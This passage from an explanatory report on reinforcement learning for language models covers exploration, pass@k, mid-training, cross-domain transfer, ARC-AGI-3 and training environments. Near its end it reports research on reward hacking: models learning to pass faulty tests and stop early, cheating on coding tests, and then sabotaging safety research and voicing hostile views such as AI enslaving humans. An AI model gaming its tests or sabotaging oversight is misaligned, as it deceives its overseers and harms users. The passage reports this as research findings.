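If both correct answers factorise 360 and only one of the six wrong answers does, factorising gets a net weight of 1 − 1/6, or +0.83, so training makes it more likely. If one correct answer and five wrong ones try to list the divisors by hand, listing gets 1/2 − 5/6, or −0.33, and becomes less likely. A simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, discards the wrong answers and trains the model to imitate the correct ones. It would reinforce listing too, because one of the correct answers includes it.

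### Why reinforcement learning needs a good starting model

When all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the group's average, so the model learns nothing from them. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, 83% of groups contain at least one correct answer. At 1%, about 8% of groups do, and at one in a billion, only one group in 125 million does. The experiment by Morris and colleagues described earlier used 90,000 attempts. At one in a billion, that many attempts would have about one chance in 11,000 of producing even one success.

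Very low odds of success are not unusual. If a solution takes 30 decisions and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a billion attempts. If pretraining raises the chance of getting each decision right to 90%, the model succeeds in 4% of attempts, and nearly three in ten groups of eight attempts contain a success. RL then has successful attempts to reinforce, even though the model still fails most of the time.

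OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya et al., 2022) is an early demonstration. It trained Minecraft agents that saw the screen and acted through a mouse and keyboard 20 times a second. To collect one log, an agent already facing a tree has to attack it for 60 actions in a row. If the agent acted at random and had a 50% chance of attacking at each step, its chance of success would be 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion.

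The web has plenty of Minecraft videos, but they don't record which keys the player pressed. The researchers paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their actions. They used these recordings to train a network to infer an action from the frames before and after it, which is easier than predicting what a player will do next. This network labeled about 70,000 hours of web video, and the researchers then trained a second network, the foundation model, to predict each action from the frames up to that point. The foundation model could chop down trees, and it built 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players.

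Baker and colleagues then used RL to train agents to make a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions. They rewarded the agents for each item needed along the way.

| Starting point for RL | Reward reached | Progress towards the pickaxe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost none | Never collected logs reliably |
| Foundation model | About 13 | Mined iron ore and made furnaces |
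| Foundation model fine-tuned on early-game videos | 25 | Made the pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| The same, with no penalty for drifting from the pretrained model | Stalled after 100,000 episodes | Got no further than crafting tables |

The second agent never learned to smelt iron, probably because the foundation model was too unlikely to try it even with the right materials. Fine-tuning on early-game videos solved this problem, although those videos were already part of the pretraining data. The agent in the last row seems to have lost skills it had not yet had a chance to use while it was learning to chop wood. A penalty for departing from the pretrained model's choices preserved those skills.

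Episodes lasted ten minutes, so the successful agents needed at most 12,000 actions. Human players made the diamond pickaxe in 12% of episodes, but the best agent made iron pickaxes more often than humans did (over 80% of episodes, against 57%). The result is strong evidence that pretraining can make exploration feasible. It is weaker evidence of transfer to a new task, because the pretraining videos showed people playing the same game and the researchers designed the rewards by hand. Training also took 1.3 million episodes, or about 25 years of play, which would be much harder to arrange outside a simulator.

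Pretraining on text can also help with tasks less similar to text prediction. Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023) attached camera inputs and action outputs to a language model and trained only these new parts with RL, on 150,000 household instructions in a simulator (*Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks*). The system completed 42% of 1,000 new tasks, compared with 25% for a smaller kind of network without language pretraining. It chose among 70 ready-made skills, such as picking up an apple, so it did not have to learn the movements.

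### Whether the training creates skills

To find out whether RL teaches a model anything new, researchers give it many attempts at each problem before and after training. *Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems. Its pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@256 is almost exactly 100%. After RL, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises to 45%, but its pass@256 falls to 50%.

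In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their starting models when given one attempt at a problem, but that the starting models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a starting model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version did when each had 128 attempts per problem. In one training run, the share of training problems solved with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

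With enough attempts, a model might guess the right answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 school maths problems that the starting model rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. On a harder contest, the starting model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. The researchers concluded that RL had made models better at finding solutions they could already produce. By contrast, fine-tuning on a stronger model's worked solutions improved results at every number of attempts tested.

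RL can make a model much more useful even if it barely improves pass@256. Someone without a reliable checker cannot pick the one good answer out of 256, so a model that is right the first time is far more valuable to them. Gains in reliability also compound over a long task. If RL raises the chance of getting each of 30 decisions right from 90% to 99%, the chance of completing the task rises from 4% to 74%. Pass@256 would barely improve, because a 4% chance per attempt already makes at least one success in 256 attempts almost certain.

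The dispute also depends on what counts as new. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines an expansion of capability as solving a problem that the starting model could not solve in any number of attempts. Language models give nearly every string of tokens some tiny probability, so by this standard the starting model could already solve almost any problem. A more practical test is whether the trained model regularly produces solutions that the starting model would not have produced in any feasible number of attempts.

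Several studies in 2025 found gains of this more practical kind. In ProRL, Liu and colleagues trained a model for much longer than usual. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) summarises the result: the model's abilities kept expanding on some hard programming tasks and unfamiliar puzzles but plateaued on others.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used an artificial task to control what the model had already learned. They first taught it functions that change a string of letters. For example, one function might reverse a string and another might repeat its last letter, so applying both to "cat" gives "tacc". The model learned to combine functions after RL on pairs of them, but not after RL on single functions. Training on pairs also let it handle longer chains it had never practised. Ordinary next-token training on the same data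 did not have this effect.

*OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained with RL on separate maths skills often scored above 69% on each skill but usually failed on problems that needed two of them together. The training had left out such combined problems, which may explain these failures, since Yuan and colleagues found that practice at combining skills was what mattered. But accuracy also stayed near zero on most of the OMEGA problems that needed a different kind of strategy, and the lack of such practice is a weaker explanation for that.

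### What pretraining and mid-training supply

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tried to reconcile these results by controlling every stage of training. They pretrained small models (100 million weights) on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied RL to problems of different lengths. On problems of the pretraining length, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on longer ones, by up to 42%. RL on problems with 17 to 20 operations did not give the same benefit, because the models almost never solved them. The most useful training problems were therefore those that a model fails on its first attempt but solves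 within many attempts.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much pretraining data about a setting a model needs before RL can extend its skills there. They put the same arithmetic into different stories, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in schools. When one kind of story made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL did not transfer the model's skills to it. When very simple examples of that story made up 1%, RL could extend the model's skills to problems with 20 operations. One per cent of 10 billion tokens is 100 million, and a rare profession might not have that much text.

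A model may also need to have seen more than one way of solving a problem. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a Qwen2.5 model to do arithmetic in an unfamiliar number system. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result, which is easier to find by working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easier to find by working backwards. When the fine-tuning examples used only one method, RL on longer problems levelled off at about 50% or 60% accuracy. When the examples used both, RL raised accuracy to at least 95%, mainly because the model learned which method suited which problem. The researchers never saw it invent a third method, though their runs were fairly short, at 500 to 1,000 steps.

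These findings may explain why the same RL method works much better on some models than on others. In 2025, several teams noticed that it improved Qwen models far more than Llama models. Zhang and colleagues discuss one possible explanation, *mid-training*, a stage between broad pretraining and RL that usually keeps next-token prediction but uses a narrower selection of data, such as worked solutions. They cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which Llama models that had mid-training on structured reasoning responded to RL about as well as stronger Qwen models. Qwen's advantage therefore seems to come more from its training data than from its architecture. Some of the advantage could also come from familiarity with the test problems, as Morris and colleagues suspected.

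Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and RL. A mixture beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Spending most of the computation on mid-training and a little on RL gave the best first attempts on problems slightly longer than those in pretraining, while spending most of it on RL worked better on much longer problems. They estimate that applying RL to one problem takes about as much computation as mid-training on 20,000 tokens, so using RL to teach a model things it could learn from text wastes computation.

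The same applies to factual knowledge. A reward of 0 or 1 indicates whether an attempt succeeded, but it does not supply facts the model lacks. *Endless Terminals* (2026) describes RL on tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. The best of the models had first been fine-tuned on 15,000 examples from a stronger model, but it still completed only 6.7% of the tasks in a separate benchmark. In about half of its failures, it stopped early with a wrong solution, often in fields such as cryptanalysis or bioinformatics that it knew too little about.

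### What work in 2026 has settled

By late 2026, the two sets of findings no longer looked contradictory. RL mostly makes a model succeed more often on problems it can already solve occasionally. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tests this directly on 29 school maths problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The pre-RL model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

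However, a model's pass@256 can fall even when it has learned to solve new problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that if a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is almost 100%. More training on that problem can hardly raise the figure, but it can concentrate the model's answers on a few approaches, so that rare solutions disappear. In their runs, some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solvable. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

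When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts failed, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on the harder benchmarks. GRPO would learn nothing from these attempts. Their version penalised the failed answers, which left more probability for untried approaches. A refined version raised pass@256 on the AIME 2025 maths contest from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of only three problems out of 30.

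In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) separated easy training problems from hard ones with a three-billion-weight Qwen model. The table gives pass@128 percentages on three maths benchmarks.

| Problems used for RL | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Easy | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
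| Hard | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on hard problems gave the best results of the three training sets, but the gains over the starting model were tiny, and the score on Minerva fell. Extending this training from 512 to 2,048 steps lowered overall pass@128, but pass@128 kept rising on the problems the starting model had never solved. The model was learning to solve new problems while forgetting how to solve easier ones. This would explain why prolonged training looks good on unfamiliar puzzles, where there is little to forget, and bad on standard maths.

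A rarely solved problem can look impossible by chance. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. The experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues is more convincing because they knew exactly what the pretraining data contained. Their model had to shrink a string of letters to a single letter using fixed rules, within a limit of 256 tokens. On the 32 hardest test problems, applying one rule at a time would have exceeded the limit, and the pretrained model solved none of them in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, it could solve such problems reliably within 16 attempts.

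It did so by merging rules. If "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" can become "a" in a single step. Pretraining had never included these merged steps. They began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and became more common than single rules by about 12,500, so a shorter run would have missed most of the change. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but levelled off, and many of the shortcuts it learned were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues report a similar result after training Qwen3-4B, a model pretrained on ordinary data, to simplify logic circuits.

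The model arguably had every rule it needed before RL and would have solved more of the problems with a higher token limit, so RL may only have given it a faster way of using those rules. But much human skill also consists of faster ways of using known rules, and the model's shortcuts worked on problems harder than any in the RL training. RL can therefore create new procedures from skills a model already has, provided that some of the training problems are within its reach and training continues for long enough, though none of these experiments shows RL supplying missing knowledge.

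*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that in such cases the gains come more from search, interaction or new information than from RL itself. This matters for new tasks because a model that can run experiments or consult documents during training can obtain information that its pretraining lacked. The reward then only has to indicate which information was useful.

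It is less clear how often RL creates new procedures in the strongest models. The controlled studies used models with at most a few billion weights, and the largest model Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion. OpenAI's o3 learned during RL to check a fast program against a slow, simple one. Researchers outside OpenAI cannot sample the model o3 was trained from, so they cannot tell whether that model already did this once in a thousand attempts.

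## Whether training in one domain improves others

Developers rarely publish their training data, so a high score on a new test can be hard to interpret. If a new model does well on contract review, its skill may have carried over from mathematics and code, or the score may reflect *coverage*, meaning that the training already included tasks much like those in the test.

### Telling transfer from coverage

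The cleanest method is to hold out a domain. Researchers train a model on debugging, for example, keep all data-analysis tasks out of that training, and compare its data-analysis scores before and after. Only people who control the training can do this, so most such experiments use small open models. The held-out domain may also have appeared in the pretraining data.

Anyone can test a finished model for transfer by giving it familiar problems under rules it has rarely or never encountered, such as those of an obscure programming language or an invented game. If the model solves them, it must have applied something it learned elsewhere. However, a low score can result from a poorly designed test as well as from a lack of transfer.

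Another way to check for transfer is to look at scores from the day a test is released, since a model finished before the test existed cannot have trained on it. Later models might have, because developers can train them on the published examples or on thousands of generated lookalikes. If later models' scores rise on many unrelated new tests at once, transfer is the more likely explanation, but a rise on the published test alone is more likely to come from training on similar examples.

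### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation designed its latest benchmark with this problem in mind. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of small puzzle games, released in March 2026, that come without instructions. Players see a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. They have to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning by experimenting. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it the first time they saw it.

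The score depends on efficiency. If a good human player needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the model needs $a$, the model receives about

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap on the credit for beating the human. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. At launch, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%.

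The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. It made the private games harder, with mostly different mechanics, because it believed that developers had already trained models for its earlier puzzles. While solving one of those puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's usual number code for the colours, although nobody had told it the code or named the benchmark. The foundation suspected that some models had trained on so many generated puzzles that little was left to work out during the test.

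Scores on the new games nevertheless rose very quickly.

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that the perfect score was the first by any model, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the standard result in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

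In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long. In July, these two changes tripled the ARC-AGI-3 score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

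*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the near-perfect result to the software around the model. The 37-point gap does show how much that software matters. But the adapted setup contains no advice about the games, so the strategies must have come from Astra. Before launch, the foundation hired researchers to build scaffolds with such advice around three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. One raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. Astra's setup, by contrast, worked on nearly all 55 games in the private set that ARC Prize used. Anyone can preserve a model's reasoning on other tasks too, so the adapted score is probably the better guide to what Astra can do with an unfamiliar problem.

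The launch scores therefore understated what the March models could do, since one of them could nearly master a game with the right help. But much of the later rise in scores is real. Even on the standard setup, Astra scored more than a hundred times the best launch score, and ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the position.

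This could be transfer from mathematics and programming, where writing down rules and tracking a position are also useful. Astra may instead have trained on similar games, since the public ones had been available for more than five months and OpenAI has not published Astra's training data. That training could have taught Astra how such games generally work, including the habit of testing each key and keeping notes, but not the particular mechanics of the private games. So Astra can at least learn new rules within a familiar kind of game. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the system impressive but wrote that nobody yet knew how robust this ability was. He expected it to be strongest on verifiable tasks.

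People can also supply the note-keeping habits themselves. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a scaffold built around Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model that, once compressed, runs on a single graphics processor. Its agents test a guess about the rules with a few actions, then record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 contest without training any weights on the test games. However, Frieder designed the system for the contest, and one of the final entries used weights trained with RL on the agents' own records. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the contest's winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. As in programming contests, specialised work has brought a weaker model to roughly the level that a stronger one reaches with general tools, though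 the contest used different private games and the scores are only loosely comparable.

### Unfamiliar programming languages

Posing a problem in an obscure programming language changes only the notation. Brainfuck, for example, has just eight commands, which move along a row of numbers and alter them one step at a time. A Befunge program is a two-dimensional grid, and execution can travel through it in any direction.

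Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, gave six models simple exercises in these languages. Each prompt contained the full rules and worked examples. Average accuracy was about 12% in Brainfuck and 29% in Befunge. OpenAI's o1, the only one of the six with extensive RL on reasoning, copied a five-character string in Brainfuck 95% of the time, while no other model managed more than 9%. But o1 sorted a list of five items in only 1% of attempts, and the others never did. In Befunge, most models could print two-letter words, but none could compute a factorial.

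Han and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning was tied to the notation in which they had learned it. They blamed next-token prediction and proposed teaching models to reason by RL from the start. To support this, they trained agents to play Go on a small board, and those that learned only by RL did better than those that first imitated human games. Go has few possible moves, and the winner can be decided automatically. They considered RL from scratch infeasible for natural language, with around 40,000 tokens to choose from at each step, and suggested starting with simpler artificial tasks.

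A year later, models still did poorly when they had to write programs in one pass. In Sharma and Chopra's *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), models solved all 80 problems in mainstream languages, but the best score in obscure languages was 11.2%. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by just 0.8 percentage points.

Letting the models run and correct their programs changed this. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six coding agents on the same problems in four of the languages. Each agent could edit files, run its programs any number of times, and submit up to three answers per problem to hidden tests. The table compares the agents' average percentage scores with those on SWE-Bench Verified, a standard benchmark of repairs to popular Python projects.

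| Agent | SWE-Bench Verified | Unfamiliar languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest effort | 78.2 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 11.3 |

Kimi K2.5 came within three points of the best agent on ordinary repairs but solved only about a ninth as many problems as that agent in the unfamiliar languages. Heavy coverage of Python in training may have helped weaker models catch up on the familiar benchmark without making them as adaptable as stronger ones.

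The two strongest agents often avoided writing the unfamiliar language themselves. In one case, Opus 4.6 wrote a Brainfuck program by hand that failed, then wrote a Python program that generated a Brainfuck program thirteen times as long, which passed. In Python, it could name the numbers it was tracking and reuse pieces that worked. When Sharma and colleagues forbade this method, Opus solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79.

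Describing the method to weaker agents made almost no difference. Giving them a small library of Python tools for it, with no solutions, raised the number of Brainfuck problems solved from 12 to 64 for Sonnet and from 5 to 53 for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 4 to 7 for Haiku. So Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could use the method once they had the tools, and the hard part for them was building and debugging those tools.

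The best agents transferred their skills mostly by turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. This approach could help with a company's private programming language or an unusual file format, but only if something like an interpreter quickly shows whether the translation worked. When they had to write Brainfuck directly, the two agents still solved about a third of the problems, so they had also learned to use the language itself to some extent.

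### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning under changed rules

These tests compare finished models, so they cannot show which kind of training made the difference. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one model, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, with either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL), then tested them under changed rules. One task was a card game in which the player combines four cards by arithmetic to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was finding a route through city streets. The models gave compass directions such as "northeast" in training, but had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

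Both copies started from the same briefly fine-tuned model and received the same amount of computation. The table shows their percentage success rates under the changed rules. For navigation, the success rate is the share of individual steps that were correct.

| Task | Starting model | More fine-tuning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, shown in pictures | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
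| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, shown in pictures | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Fine-tuning on the old rule almost destroyed the ability to navigate under the new one. RL helped, but its effect was much smaller, at only three or four percentage points in the card game. RL helped more when the rules stayed the same and the pictures changed. Training on New York streets with RL raised success on routes in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while further fine-tuning instead lowered it to 11.1%.

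RL needed some fine-tuning first. Without it, the model's answers were so long and disorganised that the scoring program could not use them, and every run failed. RL also did not help a model that had already had too much fine-tuning; the model kept applying the training rule. Allowing more attempts with feedback during RL increased the transfer gain from about half a point with one attempt to six points with ten.

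*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes much of RL's advantage in generalization to the data each method learns from, rather than to RL itself, and proposes filtering the fine-tuning examples to narrow the gap. GRPO already does some filtering, since it learns nothing from problems on which every attempt gets the same score.

### Whether mathematics training helps elsewhere

Changing the subject is a much bigger step than changing card values. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on only mathematics, using about 47,000 problems. They trained one to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model, and the other using RL with a reward for the right final answer. The table shows average scores, in per cent, across four benchmarks in each group.

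| Benchmarks | Before | Fine-tuning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other reasoning, without the planning benchmark | 36.6 | 37.5 | 46.2 |
| Conversation, instructions and common sense | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Imitation and RL gave similar results in mathematics but very different ones in ordinary conversation. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, the imitating model filled its answer with words from mathematical deliberation, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". RL had changed the original model less, so the model forgot less. They counted 14 tokens whose rank among likely words had shifted from the original model's ranking, compared with 158 for the imitating model.

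The positive transfer is harder to interpret. The third row leaves out ACPBench, a planning benchmark on which the original model scored 10.7% and both trained models scored more than 65%. Without it, fine-tuning on mathematics barely helped other reasoning, although RL still added almost ten points. (The second row uses a corrected RL average because the paper's printed figure of 60.0 does not match its four scores.) Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index that divides the average relative gain elsewhere by the average relative gain in mathematics. Relative gains are very large when the starting score is low, so ACPBench accounts for nearly nine tenths of the RL model's total relative gain on other reasoning. The starting model had only been pretrained, and some of its low scores may reflect answers in the wrong format. If so, some of the apparent transfer came from learning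 to give a clear final answer.

The experiment's result also conflicts with Tan and colleagues' finding that RL on mathematics made larger models worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues (2025) suggest a possible explanation in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*. They applied RL in six domains and tested each model on the others. Models improved at mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining data, after RL in other domains. They improved substantially at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when trained on those domains directly. If this holds generally, RL in one field mostly helps other fields that pretraining covered well, so fields with little text would benefit less.

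### Thousands of training environments

RL may transfer poorly because developers have used it on too few kinds of task. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) made this argument in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, written for their company, Mechanize. They compared the RL of 2025 to language models before GPT-3, which developers had to fine-tune for each task. They expected that training across thousands of varied environments would produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

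They estimated how much practice this would take from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. It trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years without breaks at five minutes each. The RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ calculations. Leading developers use about a thousand times as much computation for pretraining. Matching that in RL would take about 6,000 years of tasks if developers reuse each problem as often as DeepSeek did. Because that reuse could change, they gave 10,000 years as the right order of magnitude. That is about 88 million hours, or 11 million tasks that each take a person eight hours.

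*Replication training* has been proposed as a way to create more tasks than people could write by hand. A model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write a new program that behaves identically. The new program is then checked against the original. The web has a great deal of software to copy, and copying a large program could involve the equivalent of months of human work.

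Barnett and colleagues acknowledged that good tests are still hard to write and that programmers seldom copy software exactly. They doubted that replication training would lead to full automation of work, since an excellent programmer could still be poor at management or at planning outside software. They also had a commercial interest in the argument, because Mechanize builds RL environments and the essay ends with a job advertisement for engineers to work on them.

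Developers have since moved in the predicted direction. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 environments for tasks that require tools. In a separate experiment, it applied RL only to these synthetic tasks, and performance improved on outside benchmarks of customer service and tool use. A version trained with RL only on code and web search did not improve on those benchmarks. Variety therefore seems to have helped, although the synthetic tasks were also more like the benchmarks than code and web search were.

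Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, tested the value of variety more directly. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-weight Qwen3 model on 78,000 examples of computer tasks done by typing commands, then trained it on such tasks with RL. They sorted their RL environments into eight domains, trained models on different numbers of domains, and tested every model on about 300 held-out tasks from all eight. The table shows the percentage solved.

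| Domain | Before RL | RL on two domains | RL on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging (in both RL runs) | 43.5 | 52.2 | 54.3 |
| Systems (in both RL runs) | 26.2 | 46.4 | 52.4 |
| Building software | 34.4 | 45.9 | 42.6 |
| Data | 29.2 | 47.7 | 56.9 |
| Graphs | 28.1 | 53.1 | 68.8 |
| Numerical work | 45.5 | 57.6 | 69.7 |
| Security | 21.9 | 46.9 | 40.6 |
| Text | 44.4 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| All tasks | 32.3 | 49.2 | 53.9 |

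Training on only two domains, debugging and systems, improved the model's overall score by 16.9 percentage points, compared with 21.6 from training on all eight. Each of the six domains left out of the two-domain run improved by at least 11 points. Training on four domains worked about as well overall as training on eight. The results for individual domains are noisy, because each domain had only a few dozen tasks on average, but the overall pattern is good evidence of transfer.

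Yao and colleagues think RL mainly taught general working habits, such as inspecting files before changing them and giving up on an approach that keeps failing. The model had already learned most of the specific skills, such as composing a search command, in earlier training. How the model worked during an attempt predicted success fairly well, while which skills it used predicted success hardly better than chance. But habits that predicted success did not always cause it. Models that checked their work before finishing succeeded more often, yet rewarding them for checking did not raise their scores, while penalising repetition did.

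This account also suggests that habits from debugging can help a model organise a data-analysis task only if it knows how to do the individual steps. When Yao and colleagues narrowed the range of skills in the fine-tuning examples without changing the number of examples, the model did about as well before RL but clearly worse after it. The eight domains are also more alike than debugging and negotiation are, because they all used the same command line and came from one synthetic collection.

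The quality of environments mattered as much as their number. Yao and colleagues used a language model to inspect TMax, a public collection of about 15,000 environments, and found faults in more than 60% of them. Some had checkers that accepted wrong answers, and others had tests that did not match the instructions. After filtering, they kept about 3,500. Across models with 2 to 27 billion weights, RL on this smaller set produced gains 106% larger on one benchmark and 30% larger on another than RL on the full collection. The filtering also removed tasks that GPT-5.4 failed twice, so part of the improvement may have come from training on easier tasks. In an earlier run on a different, unfiltered collection, models learned to satisfy some of the tests and stop early. Their training scores rose while their scores on outside benchmarks fell.

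Combining existing environments may take less work than creating new ones. *CompoWorld* (2026) describes a way to join independent environments so that one task can require tools from several of them. With 20 environments, a developer could make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Each environment keeps its own rules, so this adds practice in carrying information from one program to another, but no new subject matter. The practice could still be useful, since Yuan and colleagues found that models learned to combine skills only when they practised combinations during RL.

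By late 2026, agents can learn the rules of an unseen game in fewer moves than most people, which is close to the quick adaptation that Barnett and colleagues predicted. It is unclear whether training in thousands of environments caused this, because the leading developers do not publish how many they use or what is in them. The public experiments mostly support transfer between software tasks with automatic checkers, and are weaker evidence about work without them.

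### When narrow training spreads in unwanted ways

Narrow training can also spread harmful behaviour. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of answers containing code with undisclosed security flaws. On a set of selected questions unrelated to coding, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. It almost disappeared when the requests in the training data said that the insecure code was for a security class, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. The model had apparently learned to behave more generally like an assistant that would secretly write such code.

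Faulty training environments can have a similar effect. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about how to cheat on coding tests, then trained it with RL in real coding environments where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users, though nobody had trained it to do either. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented these other behaviors, though it still cheated.

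## Why long tasks are harder to reach by transfer

In most of the experiments described so far, a model could try a task thousands of times and get a score soon after each attempt. Jobs like Ngo's example of a chief executive don't allow that, so a model would have to learn most of the work from quicker tasks.

Training on long tasks takes a lot of experience for each useful score. Long tasks are also harder to complete, because a model has more chances to make a mistake that ruins the result.

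### Two meanings of "horizon"

*Effective horizon length* is the average amount of experience needed during training to tell whether a small change to a model made it better or worse. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, introduced the idea in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). By her definition, quoted in the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, it depends on more than the length of the task, and is also longer when scores are rare or noisy or when important situations seldom come up.

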